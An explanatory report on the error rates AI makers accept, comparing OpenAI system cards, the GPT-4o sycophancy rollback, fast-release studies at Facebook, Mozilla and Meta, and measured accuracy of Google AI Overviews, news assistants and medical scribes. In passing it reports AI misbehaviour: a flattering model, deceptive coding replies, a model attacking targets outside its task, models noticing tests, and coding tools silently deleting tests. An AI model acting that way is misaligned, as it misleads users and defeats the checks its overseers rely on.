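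### Failure figures in system cards

For general-purpose models, the public record consists largely of the system cards that companies publish at launch. OpenAI's cards contain many failure figures, and the table below gives one each from the GPT-5 card, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to ChatGPT, and the GPT-6 Astra card. "Serious misbehaviour" means level 3 on OpenAI's severity scale, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

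| New model | Failure | Older model's rate | New model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking version), August 2025 | Deceptive responses on coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Serious misbehaviour by a coding agent | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Unsafe replies in simulated conversations about self-harm | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Serious misbehaviour by a coding agent | 0.135% | 0.063% |

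OpenAI made the coding and self-harm tests deliberately hard, so those rates do not estimate how often ordinary users encounter the failures. The rates for coding agents come from replays of real tasks inside OpenAI, but the two rows are not comparable with each other. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model in the last row, has a rate more than 13 times GPT-5.5's, but OpenAI tested it on a different set of tasks and tracked 11 categories of misbehaviour instead of six. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase came from worse behaviour and how much from looking for more kinds of it.

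Some figures come close to an accepted error rate. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5, gave 44% fewer responses with a major factual error than GPT-4o, whose rate was 20.6%. This means OpenAI launched a model that made a major factual error in about one in nine responses to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns might break its harassment policy if no other safeguards were in place.

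Factual errors have continued to fall. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra.

In the parts of these four cards on prohibited content and hallucination, OpenAI names no rate that would have stopped the launch. The "safety bar" in its cards for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra still has no number. OpenAI instead compares each model with an earlier one. If the difference is not statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly explain it, OpenAI generally describes the two as comparable. This comparison could serve as a rough limit, under which no model may be clearly worse than the one it replaces.

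OpenAI has not kept to such a rule, however. It launched gpt-5-main despite statistically significant declines in performance on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. Its researchers had judged the sexual material low in severity, and the company promised improvements. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on gore, sexual content and conversations about self-harm. OpenAI added a separate filter for graphic sexual material.

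The comparison can also miss large changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.906 on OpenAI's extremism test, down from its predecessor's 0.943. Unsafe replies therefore rose from 5.7% to 9.4%, an increase OpenAI did not find significant. The scores match 48 and 50 passes out of 53, which suggests that the test has only about 53 prompts, though OpenAI does not confirm this. With so few prompts, failures would have to roughly triple before a standard statistical test could distinguish the increase from chance.

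Frontier safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, set thresholds for a model's capabilities rather than for how often it errs. Crossing one does not necessarily stop a launch. OpenAI found that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, strengthened its safeguards and released the model.

Outside readers have questioned what some of the scores mean. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi noted that resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, had fallen from 99.8% to 96.3% on OpenAI's test, which means failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. But thezvi thought the earlier score was too high for a realistic test. Transformer, an AI news site, quoted the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who did not find it encouraging that several specific kinds of misbehaviour had dropped from high rates to about zero in Astra. A developer can remove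 the behaviours it tests for without removing related ones. OpenAI replies in part that it built several of the tests only after it finished training the model.

A company could truthfully publish very different failure rates for the same model, because a small change in a test's instructions can greatly change the result. In a test that OpenAI included in Astra's card, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulation. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

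Models may also behave differently when their reasoning treats a task as a possible test. Astra's reasoning did so in 9.6% of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded the tasks that either model's reasoning treated this way, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This result supports the comparison between the models more than the absolute rate.

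The largest gap in the public record exists because companies publish system cards when they launch models. If a company holds back a release because the model makes too many errors, it may not publish a card, so the public record would not show the error rate the company considered too high.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has been more open about one launch that went wrong. It published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then, on 2 May 2025, a long post-mortem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes both to explain the causes. Both are OpenAI's account of itself, but in the post-mortem it admits things a company would have little reason to invent.

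The problem began in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, *reward signals* score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings were useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift towards flattery. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

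OpenAI then reviewed the updated model in four ways. Offline evaluations tested it on fixed sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked with it to judge how it behaved. Safety evaluations covered misuse and the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and tracked their ratings, which of two answers they preferred and how they used the product.

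Only the safety evaluations could block the launch. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were working on emotional reliance, but neither had led to a test that an update had to pass.

The A/B test was a poor substitute because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to judge the result. If people like flattery, both the training and the test will favour it. A larger test would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

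During the spot checks, testers felt uneasy about the model but did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to users' positive response in the A/B test.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Uber's sample schedule, by comparison, takes five days to bring a feature to everyone. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early use and reading feedback, and by Sunday the company saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it made its stopgap change to ChatGPT's standing instructions. On Monday 28 April it began the full rollback, which took a day because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

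About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a fault that lasted a long weekend could reach many of them. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the share of sycophantic replies before or after the update, or mentions a numerical limit that triggered the rollback.

### What happened to the promises

OpenAI promised in the post-mortem to make behaviour problems grounds for blocking a launch and to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It said it would give spot checks more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

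Within about three months, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy itself, not only whether people liked the model. In August 2025, it reported that gpt-5-main scored 0.052 on its offline sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so some improvement on a related test is unsurprising. Early A/B tests provided better evidence. In real conversations, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

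For an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added new sets of test conversations on emotional reliance and mental health, and published results for the old and new versions. It has reported on sycophancy less consistently. The contents list of its card for the August 2026 update includes sections on hallucination, health and mental health, but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy privately.

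The same card is evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise to communicate better, since it documents a product update and discloses where the new version did worse. The evidence that OpenAI followed through on its proposal to let interested users opt in to early testing is weaker. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5 before its release, but OpenAI does not present this as the proposed opt-in phase.

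OpenAI now runs blocking evaluations, which a model must pass before wide internal use. For GPT-6 Astra, these tested alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers and users intend, and a period of restricted use followed. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the company's new safeguards. It did so because of Astra's hacking ability and what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier models had misbehaved seriously while working on hard cybersecurity problems. Sycophancy did not prompt the pause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the blocking tests among the protections for Astra but does not state what result counts as a pass.

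The release of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 is a harder case. The model's rate of unsafe replies in simulated conversations about self-harm had tripled, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI released it, noting that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, and said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the two results differed. OpenAI had also checked GPT-5.5 Instant in online experiments after a decline in its emotional reliance score that was not statistically significant.

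In 2025 OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Its decision in 2026 does not clearly break that promise. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and the online experiments checked directly for bad replies, unlike the GPT-4o test. But OpenAI does not give the size of the experiments, which matters when failures are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm and 1% of those contain an unsafe reply. An experiment with 100,000 conversations would, on average, turn up one such case with the old model and three if the rate had tripled, a difference that could easily be chance.

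## Studies of faster release in ordinary software

Web companies were releasing software quickly and repairing it afterwards long before ChatGPT, and researchers have studied whether this makes software fail more. The answer depends on whether they count the total number of faults or the *change failure rate*, which is the share of deployments that cause a fault needing repair. If a company goes from 1,000 deployments a month to 10,000 and its change failure rate stays at 1%, its users face 100 faults a month instead of 10. The rate would have to fall to 0.1% to keep the number of faults at 10.

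### Facebook and OANDA

The rate does seem to have fallen at Facebook, at least for the worst faults. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) examined Facebook's releases from 2008 to 2014, when its engineering staff grew 20-fold and its code 50-fold. Developers tested their own code, with no separate testing team, and each released 3.5 updates a week on average. Employees logged each failure they noticed in a database, and someone graded it as critical, medium or low priority. The database held more than 4,750 failures.

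The number of critical failures at Facebook stayed almost constant however many deployments it made in a month, while less serious failures increased. On the trend lines that Savor and colleagues fitted, an extra 10,000 deployments a month was associated with about 4 more critical failures, 13 more medium ones and 61 more low-priority ones.

It's hard to know how much of the result came from fast release, because Facebook was also improving its tools and emphasizing quality more in those years, and there was no similar company that kept releasing slowly to compare it with. The study counted a failure only if an employee noticed it. Three of the six authors worked for the companies they studied, two at Facebook and one at OANDA, a currency trading firm. But the study reaches only the fairly modest conclusion that a company can keep quality under control while deploying continuously.

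The same paper describes a period, from about January 2009 to July 2010, when Facebook went too fast. Developers' output surged, and so did the number of hotfixes, which are urgent repairs to live software. Facebook then gave up some output to improve quality. Savor and colleagues write that companies often can't work out the right trade-off in advance and may need several attempts. On this account, Facebook arrived at its accepted error rate partly by trial and error.

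OANDA kept no database of failures, but it released the same software at two speeds, which allows a rare comparison. It updated its own trading system continuously and also supplied a version to several large banks, which did not allow continuous updates. The banks' customers waited many months for fixes to bugs that irritated them but that the banks considered non-critical. Each release to the banks contained thousands of changes, so OANDA tested it much more heavily, and when something failed, engineers struggled to find the cause. By then the developers were several versions ahead and resented repairing obsolete software. This is the engineers' own account and includes no failure counts, but it plausibly explains how slow release can make faults harder to repair.

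### Facebook's phone apps

Facebook's phone apps provide a better test of speed, because the company shortened the time between releases in a few distinct steps. Rossi, Shibley and colleagues report in *Continuous Deployment of Mobile Software at Facebook* (2016) that the Android app went from a release every eight weeks to one every week over four years, and the iPhone app from every four weeks to every two. The crash rate didn't jump at these steps, as it should have if faster release caused more crashes. Each release since 2012 had either one critical fault or none.

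Android crashes did rise in the first half of 2015. Rossi and colleagues attribute the rise to a broader definition of a crash and to third-party code that Facebook had added to the app. They scaled the published crash rates to hide the real values, so outsiders can see that the rate held steady but not what rate Facebook accepted. Three of the six authors worked at Facebook.

Facebook has a written limit on crash rates. When a type of crash exceeds it, software automatically files the crash as a fault that blocks the launch. Facebook needs to be stricter with phone apps than with its website because it can't easily withdraw a bad version. A rollback requires the cooperation of Apple or another distributor, and users decide when to update.

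Facebook has volunteers try each Android version before the public does. Tens of thousands of people use an early "alpha" version, and about 3 million use a later "beta". The public version is then released over three days, first to 20% of users, then to 50%, then to everyone. The alpha version crashes roughly ten times as often as the public one, so without these volunteers many more people would have experienced those crashes. Facebook also pays about 100 contractors to test the apps by hand.

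Frequent releases may prevent some faults. Developers hurried to submit code on the last day before each release closed, and that code needed more repairs. Rossi and colleagues suggest that weekly releases reduce the temptation to rush, because a developer who misses the deadline waits only a week for the next release.

### Firefox after Chrome

Firefox is a clearer case of competition speeding up releases. Mozilla released a major version of the browser about once a year until March 2011, then switched to one every six weeks, partly because Google's fast-changing Chrome was taking its users. Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues compared versions from before and after the switch in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, using Mozilla's public crash and bug records from 2010 and 2011. Khomh, Adams and colleagues extended the work in *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software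 quality* (2014) and asked Mozilla staff about the results. All the researchers worked at universities.

The researchers found no significant difference in the daily number of crash-related bug reports or crashes. But when Firefox did crash, it crashed sooner, with the median time from starting the browser to a crash falling from 660 seconds to 360. This figure covers only sessions that ended in a crash, so it does not mean that a typical user's browser failed every six minutes. The researchers also did not divide the daily crash counts by the number of people using each version, which weakens that comparison.

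Fast release may not have caused the earlier crashes. Khomh and colleagues contacted six Mozilla employees, and two replied. One thought the cause was probably large changes made around the time of Firefox 4, which merely coincided with the new schedule. The other suspected problems with combining code from many parallel projects, which had become more common under the new schedule.

Mozilla repaired bugs faster after the switch but repaired a smaller share of them. It fixed at least half of the reported post-release bugs in almost every version on the old schedule, but in no version on the new one. A Mozilla engineer explained that developers now pushed the harder bugs into later releases. Still, repairs reached people sooner. After the release of Firefox 6, 7 and 8, the share of crash reports from older versions fell below half in three to five weeks, compared with seven to nine weeks for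 Firefox 3.6, 4 and 5.

Testing changed more than failure counts did. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, by Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues, analysed 312,502 runs of Mozilla's mostly manual tests from 2006 to 2012. The table gives its results beside those on bugs and crashes.

| Firefox | Old schedule | Six-week schedule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix a bug after release | 16 days | 6 days | Khomh and colleagues |
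| Median running time before a crash | 660 seconds | 360 seconds | Khomh and colleagues |
| Median test runs per day | 51 | 127 | Mäntylä and colleagues |
| Different tests run on one version | Almost 1,100 (Firefox 4) | 100 (Firefox 12) | Mäntylä and colleagues |
| People who ran tests | 6,010 | 105 | Mäntylä and colleagues |

Mozilla's testers ran more tests each day but repeated a much narrower set. A Mozilla quality engineer told the researchers that the team had "cut the fat" and concentrated on the parts most likely to fail. The number of people testing on a typical day fell from 1.7 to 1. The drop in the total number of testers exaggerates the change, because the records cover several more years of the old schedule. Mozilla had moved some tests, such as those for different languages, to automated systems that these records don't include.

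Reported bugs did not clearly rise even though testing narrowed so much. Many of the abandoned tests may have been finding very little, since about 98% of all test runs passed. But users were also finding some of the faults that testers had missed. The quality engineer said that Mozilla often did not hear about problems until after release, "in effect turning our release early adopters into beta testers". Unlike the volunteers who try Facebook's alpha version, those users did not necessarily know they were testing the software.

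Many of Mozilla's business customers didn't want faster releases because they couldn't check each new version before the next one arrived. Mozilla created a separate edition for them, which it supports with security fixes for 54 weeks.

### How companies keep fast releases from failing

Facebook and OANDA combine several protections. A colleague reviews each change, and automated tests run before it joins the shared code. For phone apps, Facebook aims to return the first test results within ten minutes. The changes are small, with a median of 33 lines at Facebook, so engineers have less code to check when something breaks. New code goes first to employees or a small share of users, as in a canary release. After release, software detects crashes, compares them with recent changes and alerts the developer whose code probably caused them. Engineers can then roll back the change or switch off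 the feature from Facebook's servers.

The tools that support fast releases cost money. Facebook had about 5% of its engineers working on them, and OANDA, a much smaller company, had 15%. A company that copies the fast releases without paying for the tools should not expect Facebook's results.

The tools also work only if people act on the results. OANDA had used continuous deployment successfully for several years when a bad release cost it a significant amount of money within seconds. An automated test had caught the bug, but staff had ignored the warning because the tests produced so many false alarms. Managers wanted more approvals and a separate testing team, but the engineers persuaded them to improve the automated tests instead and to consider the results in every decision to deploy.

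Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since added a score for how risky each change is. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a statistical model whose inputs include how many files a change touches, how experienced its author is and whether the same files have caused severe faults before. Meta can use the scores to accept less risk when a fault would be especially damaging. It holds back the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends, when fewer engineers are around to make repairs, and the riskiest 50% in periods of very heavy use, such as Black Friday. Developers can wait, make the change safer or ask a manager for an exception.

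The paper, whose authors all worked at Meta, also shows how hard it is to predict rare faults. Of the 181,052 changes in its test data, 305 (about 0.17%) caused a severe fault. Holding back the riskiest 10% of changes would have caught 27.9% of those faults with the model Meta was using, and 42.3% with the best experimental one, a language model trained on past changes. With the existing model, Meta would have delayed about 18,100 changes to catch 85 bad ones, or roughly 213 for each severe fault caught, compared with about 140 with the experimental model. Both models would have missed most of the severe faults. These results come from past data, so they measure how well the models identify bad changes, not how many faults Meta prevented.

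### What AI-written code has done

AI coding tools have strained these protections by producing changes faster than people can review them. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, and that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. Over the same period, the average change roughly doubled in length, and reviewers got to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours.

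Meta responded by letting software approve some changes without a human reviewer. The system, RADAR, first excludes certain sensitive code and unapproved sources of automated changes. It then checks the risk score and has a language model read most of the changes. By default, a change written by a person must be among the safest 5% to qualify. The limit is the safest 50% for AI-generated changes from sources with a good record, which requires no production incidents in the past 60 days.

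RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes. Developers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these figures don't show that it reviews code better than people do. In the 2024 paper's data, where changes went through ordinary peer review, the half that Meta's model scored as safer caused less than a fifth as many severe faults as the other half. Adams and colleagues, all from Meta, acknowledge that their comparison is not a causal estimate.

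Meta has also loosened one of RADAR's limits, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The paper doesn't give separate failure rates for before and after Meta loosened the limit, only rates for all reviewed changes together. These rates show that the changes were safe as a group, but not whether the extra ones were riskier.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study by outside researchers, gives a better idea of what happens when AI sharply increases output. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer merged into the code each month. After ten months, they had nearly done so, and AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

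The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did later repairs. This is encouraging, but if output per developer doubles and that share stays the same, each developer produces twice as many reversed changes. The company probably considers this worthwhile, since it also gets twice as many changes that work. Its customers may disagree if the faulty changes do much harm before someone reverses them.

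Code review deteriorated more visibly. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated reviewers covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Some faults may have got past them and remained undiscovered by April 2026. The company also gave its developers commercial AI tools without spending limits. He and his colleagues, none of whom worked there, consider it an unusually favourable site.

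### Why the surveys look worse

DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, ran a much broader survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. Its report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), links greater use of AI to higher *throughput*, which covers how quickly and how often teams deliver changes, but also to greater *instability*. DORA measures instability by combining the change failure rate with the rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned and follow an incident. A year earlier, it had linked AI to worse results on both speed and stability.

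The survey does not show how many percentage points AI adds to the failure rate. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the group had measured effects relative to the spread of respondents' answers, and that the improvements were not huge. DORA's 2026 report on whether AI coding tools pay for themselves includes a sample calculation in which the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime (InfoQ, 2026). Those two rates are assumptions for the calculation, not survey results.

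DORA and He's team may both be right, partly because DORA asked about deployments, while He and colleagues counted individual pull requests, and one deployment can contain many of them. If each pull request has a 0.5% chance of causing a fault, a deployment that contains 10 will fail about 4.9% of the time, and one that contains 20 about 9.5%. So if AI doubles the number of pull requests and the company deploys no more often, its change failure rate nearly doubles, even though individual changes are no riskier. Deploying twice as often would keep the rate at 4.9%, but the number of failed deployments would still double.

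The two sources also made different comparisons. DORA compared people who used AI more with people who used it less, and teams under pressure to deliver might both use more AI and break more things. The company that He and colleagues studied had money, willing managers and unlimited tools, so an average company may do worse. Timing could also matter, because DORA finished its survey in July 2025, before most of the growth in AI use at that company, and coding models improved considerably in between.

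Companies that sell tools for measuring engineers' work have published more alarming figures. Faros, in a 2026 report on data from 22,000 developers, found that production incidents per pull request had more than tripled, rising by 242.7%. That is very hard to reconcile with a flat rate of reversed changes, even though incidents and reversals are different measures. DX, another such company, reports that many organisations' change failure rates now vary by three percentage points around a benchmark of 4%. If so, a company that measured its rate twice could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of AI, or miss a real effect. Faros and DX both benefit if customers worry about this, so their figures deserve less weight than the study by He and colleagues, though their data covers many more companies.

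### When fast release is safe, and whether chatbots qualify

These studies suggest that fast release is safe when a company notices faults quickly, can reverse them cheaply and limits the harm each one does. The harm from a bad change is roughly

harm = people exposed × harm per person per hour × hours until reversal

where the hours include the time it takes to notice the fault. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day and an update spoils 1% of them. If the company gives the update to 1% of users and reverses it within an hour, it produces about 400 bad answers. If everyone gets the update and the company takes four days to notice and reverse it, it produces 4 million.

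Chatbots compare worst with ordinary software in how easily their faults can be detected. Facebook's phone app reports its own crashes, and software traces them to recent changes, but a chatbot's false answer triggers no such report. OpenAI needed user feedback to recognise the flattery in GPT-4o, which took about three days.

Faults in code are easier to notice, but a coding assistant can interfere with the checks. In the foreword to DORA's 2025 report, the software researcher Gene Kim describes AI tools silently deleting tests. A developer who sees every remaining test pass may then release the faulty code with more confidence.

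A chatbot's maker can usually restore an old version without seeking Apple's approval or waiting for users to update, but that does not help with a fault that every version shares, such as inventing facts. Engineers can also withdraw a separate feature, such as web search, or undo a small edit to the chatbot's standing instructions. The evidence from ordinary software is a reasonable guide to changes like those, but a much poorer guide to replacing the whole model, which is very different from a 33-line change.

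How much harm a fault does depends on what people use the product for. A chatbot's maker cannot undo the effects of dangerous medical advice that someone has already followed. OANDA's loss shows the same problem in ordinary software, where a release can lose money within seconds, before engineers can reverse it.

OANDA had one protection that suits AI agents well. It ran new software on a demonstration system, where customers traded with virtual money, before releasing it to the real trading system. The demonstration system had more users than the real one, and none of them could lose real money there. A company can similarly let a new coding agent work on a copy of a customer's files and have a person approve the result. An agent with permission to delete the customer's live database has no such protection, and a backup would protect the customer better than a low error rate in testing.

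## Measured error rates of AI products already on sale

Outsiders can learn what error rates companies accept by testing products on sale, without internal documents. If a chatbot gets 9% of a set of questions wrong and its maker knowingly leaves it on sale, the maker accepts an error rate of at least 9% on questions like those. As with OpenAI's launch forecasts, the figure doesn't show the highest error rate the company would accept.

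There are other reasons to be careful with this inference. Test questions are often harder than the ones people ask. The company may never have measured the failure that outsiders found. If it has no better model to offer, it is choosing between this error rate and no product, and the rate mostly reflects the limits of the technology. AI products also change so often that a published rate may describe a version that is no longer available.

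### Google's AI Overviews

Google has placed AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its ordinary search results since a troubled launch in 2024. At the request of The New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi tested them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI compiled to test language models. The Times published the results in April 2026, and the Miami Herald ran the same article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google used its Gemini 2 model to answer the most complex questions, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

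*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, reports that the company could assess only 1,609 of the February overviews. It left out any whose citations it could not trace to an exact passage on a web page. Of those it assessed, 39% were right and made only claims that the cited passages supported. Another 52% were right but made at least one claim that the cited passages did not support.

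Such unsupported claims became more common between the two rounds. The Times reported that links did not fully support 37% of correct answers in October and 56% in February. Webb gives the same percentages for 158 questions on which Oumi had usable overviews from both rounds, but as shares of all answers, right or wrong. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The rise is probably too large to be chance on either reading, but the fall in wrong answers on those 158 questions, from 11% to 6%, could be due to chance.

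An unsupported claim may still be true, and Google's model may have drawn on text that the overview did not cite. But such a claim is harder for readers to check, and Google tells them in small print to double-check the answers. When Oumi asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview gave 1987 instead of 1986. One of its three links led to a Facebook page that did not mention the date, and another to a Wikipedia article that gave both years.

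Google rejected the study. A spokesperson quoted in Ortiz (2026), *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, said that the study used one AI to grade another, on an old benchmark full of errors, and that the questions did not resemble real searches.

The last objection is the strongest. OpenAI kept a question in SimpleQA only if at least one of two older models, GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, had answered it incorrectly, so the set is harder than a random sample of facts. But according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, OpenAI designed the questions for models without internet access, and AI Overviews can search the web. In Google's own test, Gemini 3 on its own gave incorrect information 28% of the time. SimpleQA also leaves out questions without a single undisputed answer, which include many of the medical questions people type into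 Google.

Errors in the benchmark probably matter less. Google prefers its own corrected version, which has about a quarter of the questions. Webb reports that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by at most about three percentage points. A correction of that size would lower the February error rate from 9% to about 6%.

The AI graders are harder to assess. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether each answer was right and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the sources supported it. Staff checked a sample by hand, including 25 accurate overviews on which HallOumi++ made few mistakes. This offers some reassurance, but the sample was small, and Oumi sells tools for building models like HallOumi++.

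Google also told Ortiz that AI Overviews "clear the same high-quality bar" as its other search features. Like OpenAI's safety bar, this one has no published number. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data. The public evidence supports only the conclusion that Google accepted an error rate of roughly 6% to 9% on difficult factual questions in early 2026. Its rate on ordinary searches could be quite different.

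### How many wrong answers an hour?

The Times calculated that AI Overviews produce tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If every search showed an overview and 9% of overviews were wrong, Google would produce about 51 million wrong overviews an hour.

But many searches don't display an overview, and the total depends heavily on how many do. *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a figure of up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour, which is what a 9% error rate would produce if half of all searches displayed an overview. The table also includes an invented 3% error rate to illustrate the total if real searches are much easier than SimpleQA.

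| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong overviews an hour if 9% are wrong | If 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 17 million |
| 50% | 26 million | 8.6 million |
| 20% | 10 million | 3.4 million |
| 10% | 5.1 million | 1.7 million |

At an error rate of 9%, the number of overviews with errors passes 10 million an hour only if at least one search in five displays an overview. At 3%, more than half of searches would have to display one. "Tens of millions" is therefore possible but towards the high end, and "millions" is a much safer estimate.

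Even an accurate count would not equal the number of people misled, because some users skip the overview and others notice the mistake. The Decoder also points out that ordinary web pages contain errors, and that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers without the overview. Google could reasonably accept a 9% error rate if the first few links would have misled people just as often, but if those links are right 98% of the time, the overview is making search worse.

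### Assistants answering questions about the news

A test on news came closer to real use. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study run by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries assessed the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service. They used 30 core questions that audiences had asked, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. They put these questions to the assistants in 14 languages in late May and early June 2025.

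Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. The possible ratings were no issues, some issues or significant issues. An accompanying guide, also by the EBU and BBC, describes a significant issue as one that "could materially mislead the user".

By that standard, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The EBU and BBC also gave results for each product:

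| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The headline figure of 45% can mislead, because an answer could be entirely true and still fail for lack of a proper source. The 20% figure for accuracy is closer to what most people mean by an error rate. Results also varied greatly by type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

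The raters had a stake in the results, because their employers lose readers to AI assistants and want more control over how AI companies use their work. The questions also began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible. Few ordinary users would make that request, and it probably gave the assistants more chances to get a source wrong. Still, trained journalists are better able than most users to notice that a quotation has changed or that a link does not support a claim.

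All four companies kept their assistants available. An earlier BBC test, published in February 2025, had already found significant issues in 51% of answers. When the BBC's journalists repeated the exercise for the larger study, the figure was 37%. The assistants therefore improved in a few months while staying on the market, as supporters of release-first practice would expect. The share of questions they refused also fell, from 3% in the first BBC test to 0.5% (17 of 3,113) in the larger study.

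Gemini's sourcing is the clearest evidence here of a company accepting more errors than it had to. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while three rivals answering the same questions at the same time stayed below 25%, so the limits of the technology can't explain Google's rate. Google may not have known how bad the sourcing was, or it may have known and prioritized something else. According to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, Google had previously said on its website that it welcomed feedback to keep improving Gemini.

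### Notes of medical consultations

Much lower error rates can be serious in medicine. Some doctors now use AI tools that turn a recorded consultation into a written note. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Elham Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes, and the clinicians found invented material in 1.47% of them. They graded 44% of the inventions as major, meaning the mistake could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Omissions were more common, at 3.45%.

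At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 36% of 30-sentence notes will contain something invented and about 18% will contain a major invention, assuming errors occur independently. A doctor who signs 20 such notes a day would need to catch three or four major inventions.

These figures come from 18 experimental setups, some better than others, so they don't give the error rate of a tool that a clinic can buy. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, which makes such a tool. They reported that better prompts and procedures reduced major errors below the rates that earlier studies found in notes written by people. That is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy one. It also matters whether doctors read the drafts carefully, because a vendor that relies on doctors to catch mistakes can accept a higher error rate in its software than the hospital accepts in its records.

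### Why direct rivals guess at such different rates

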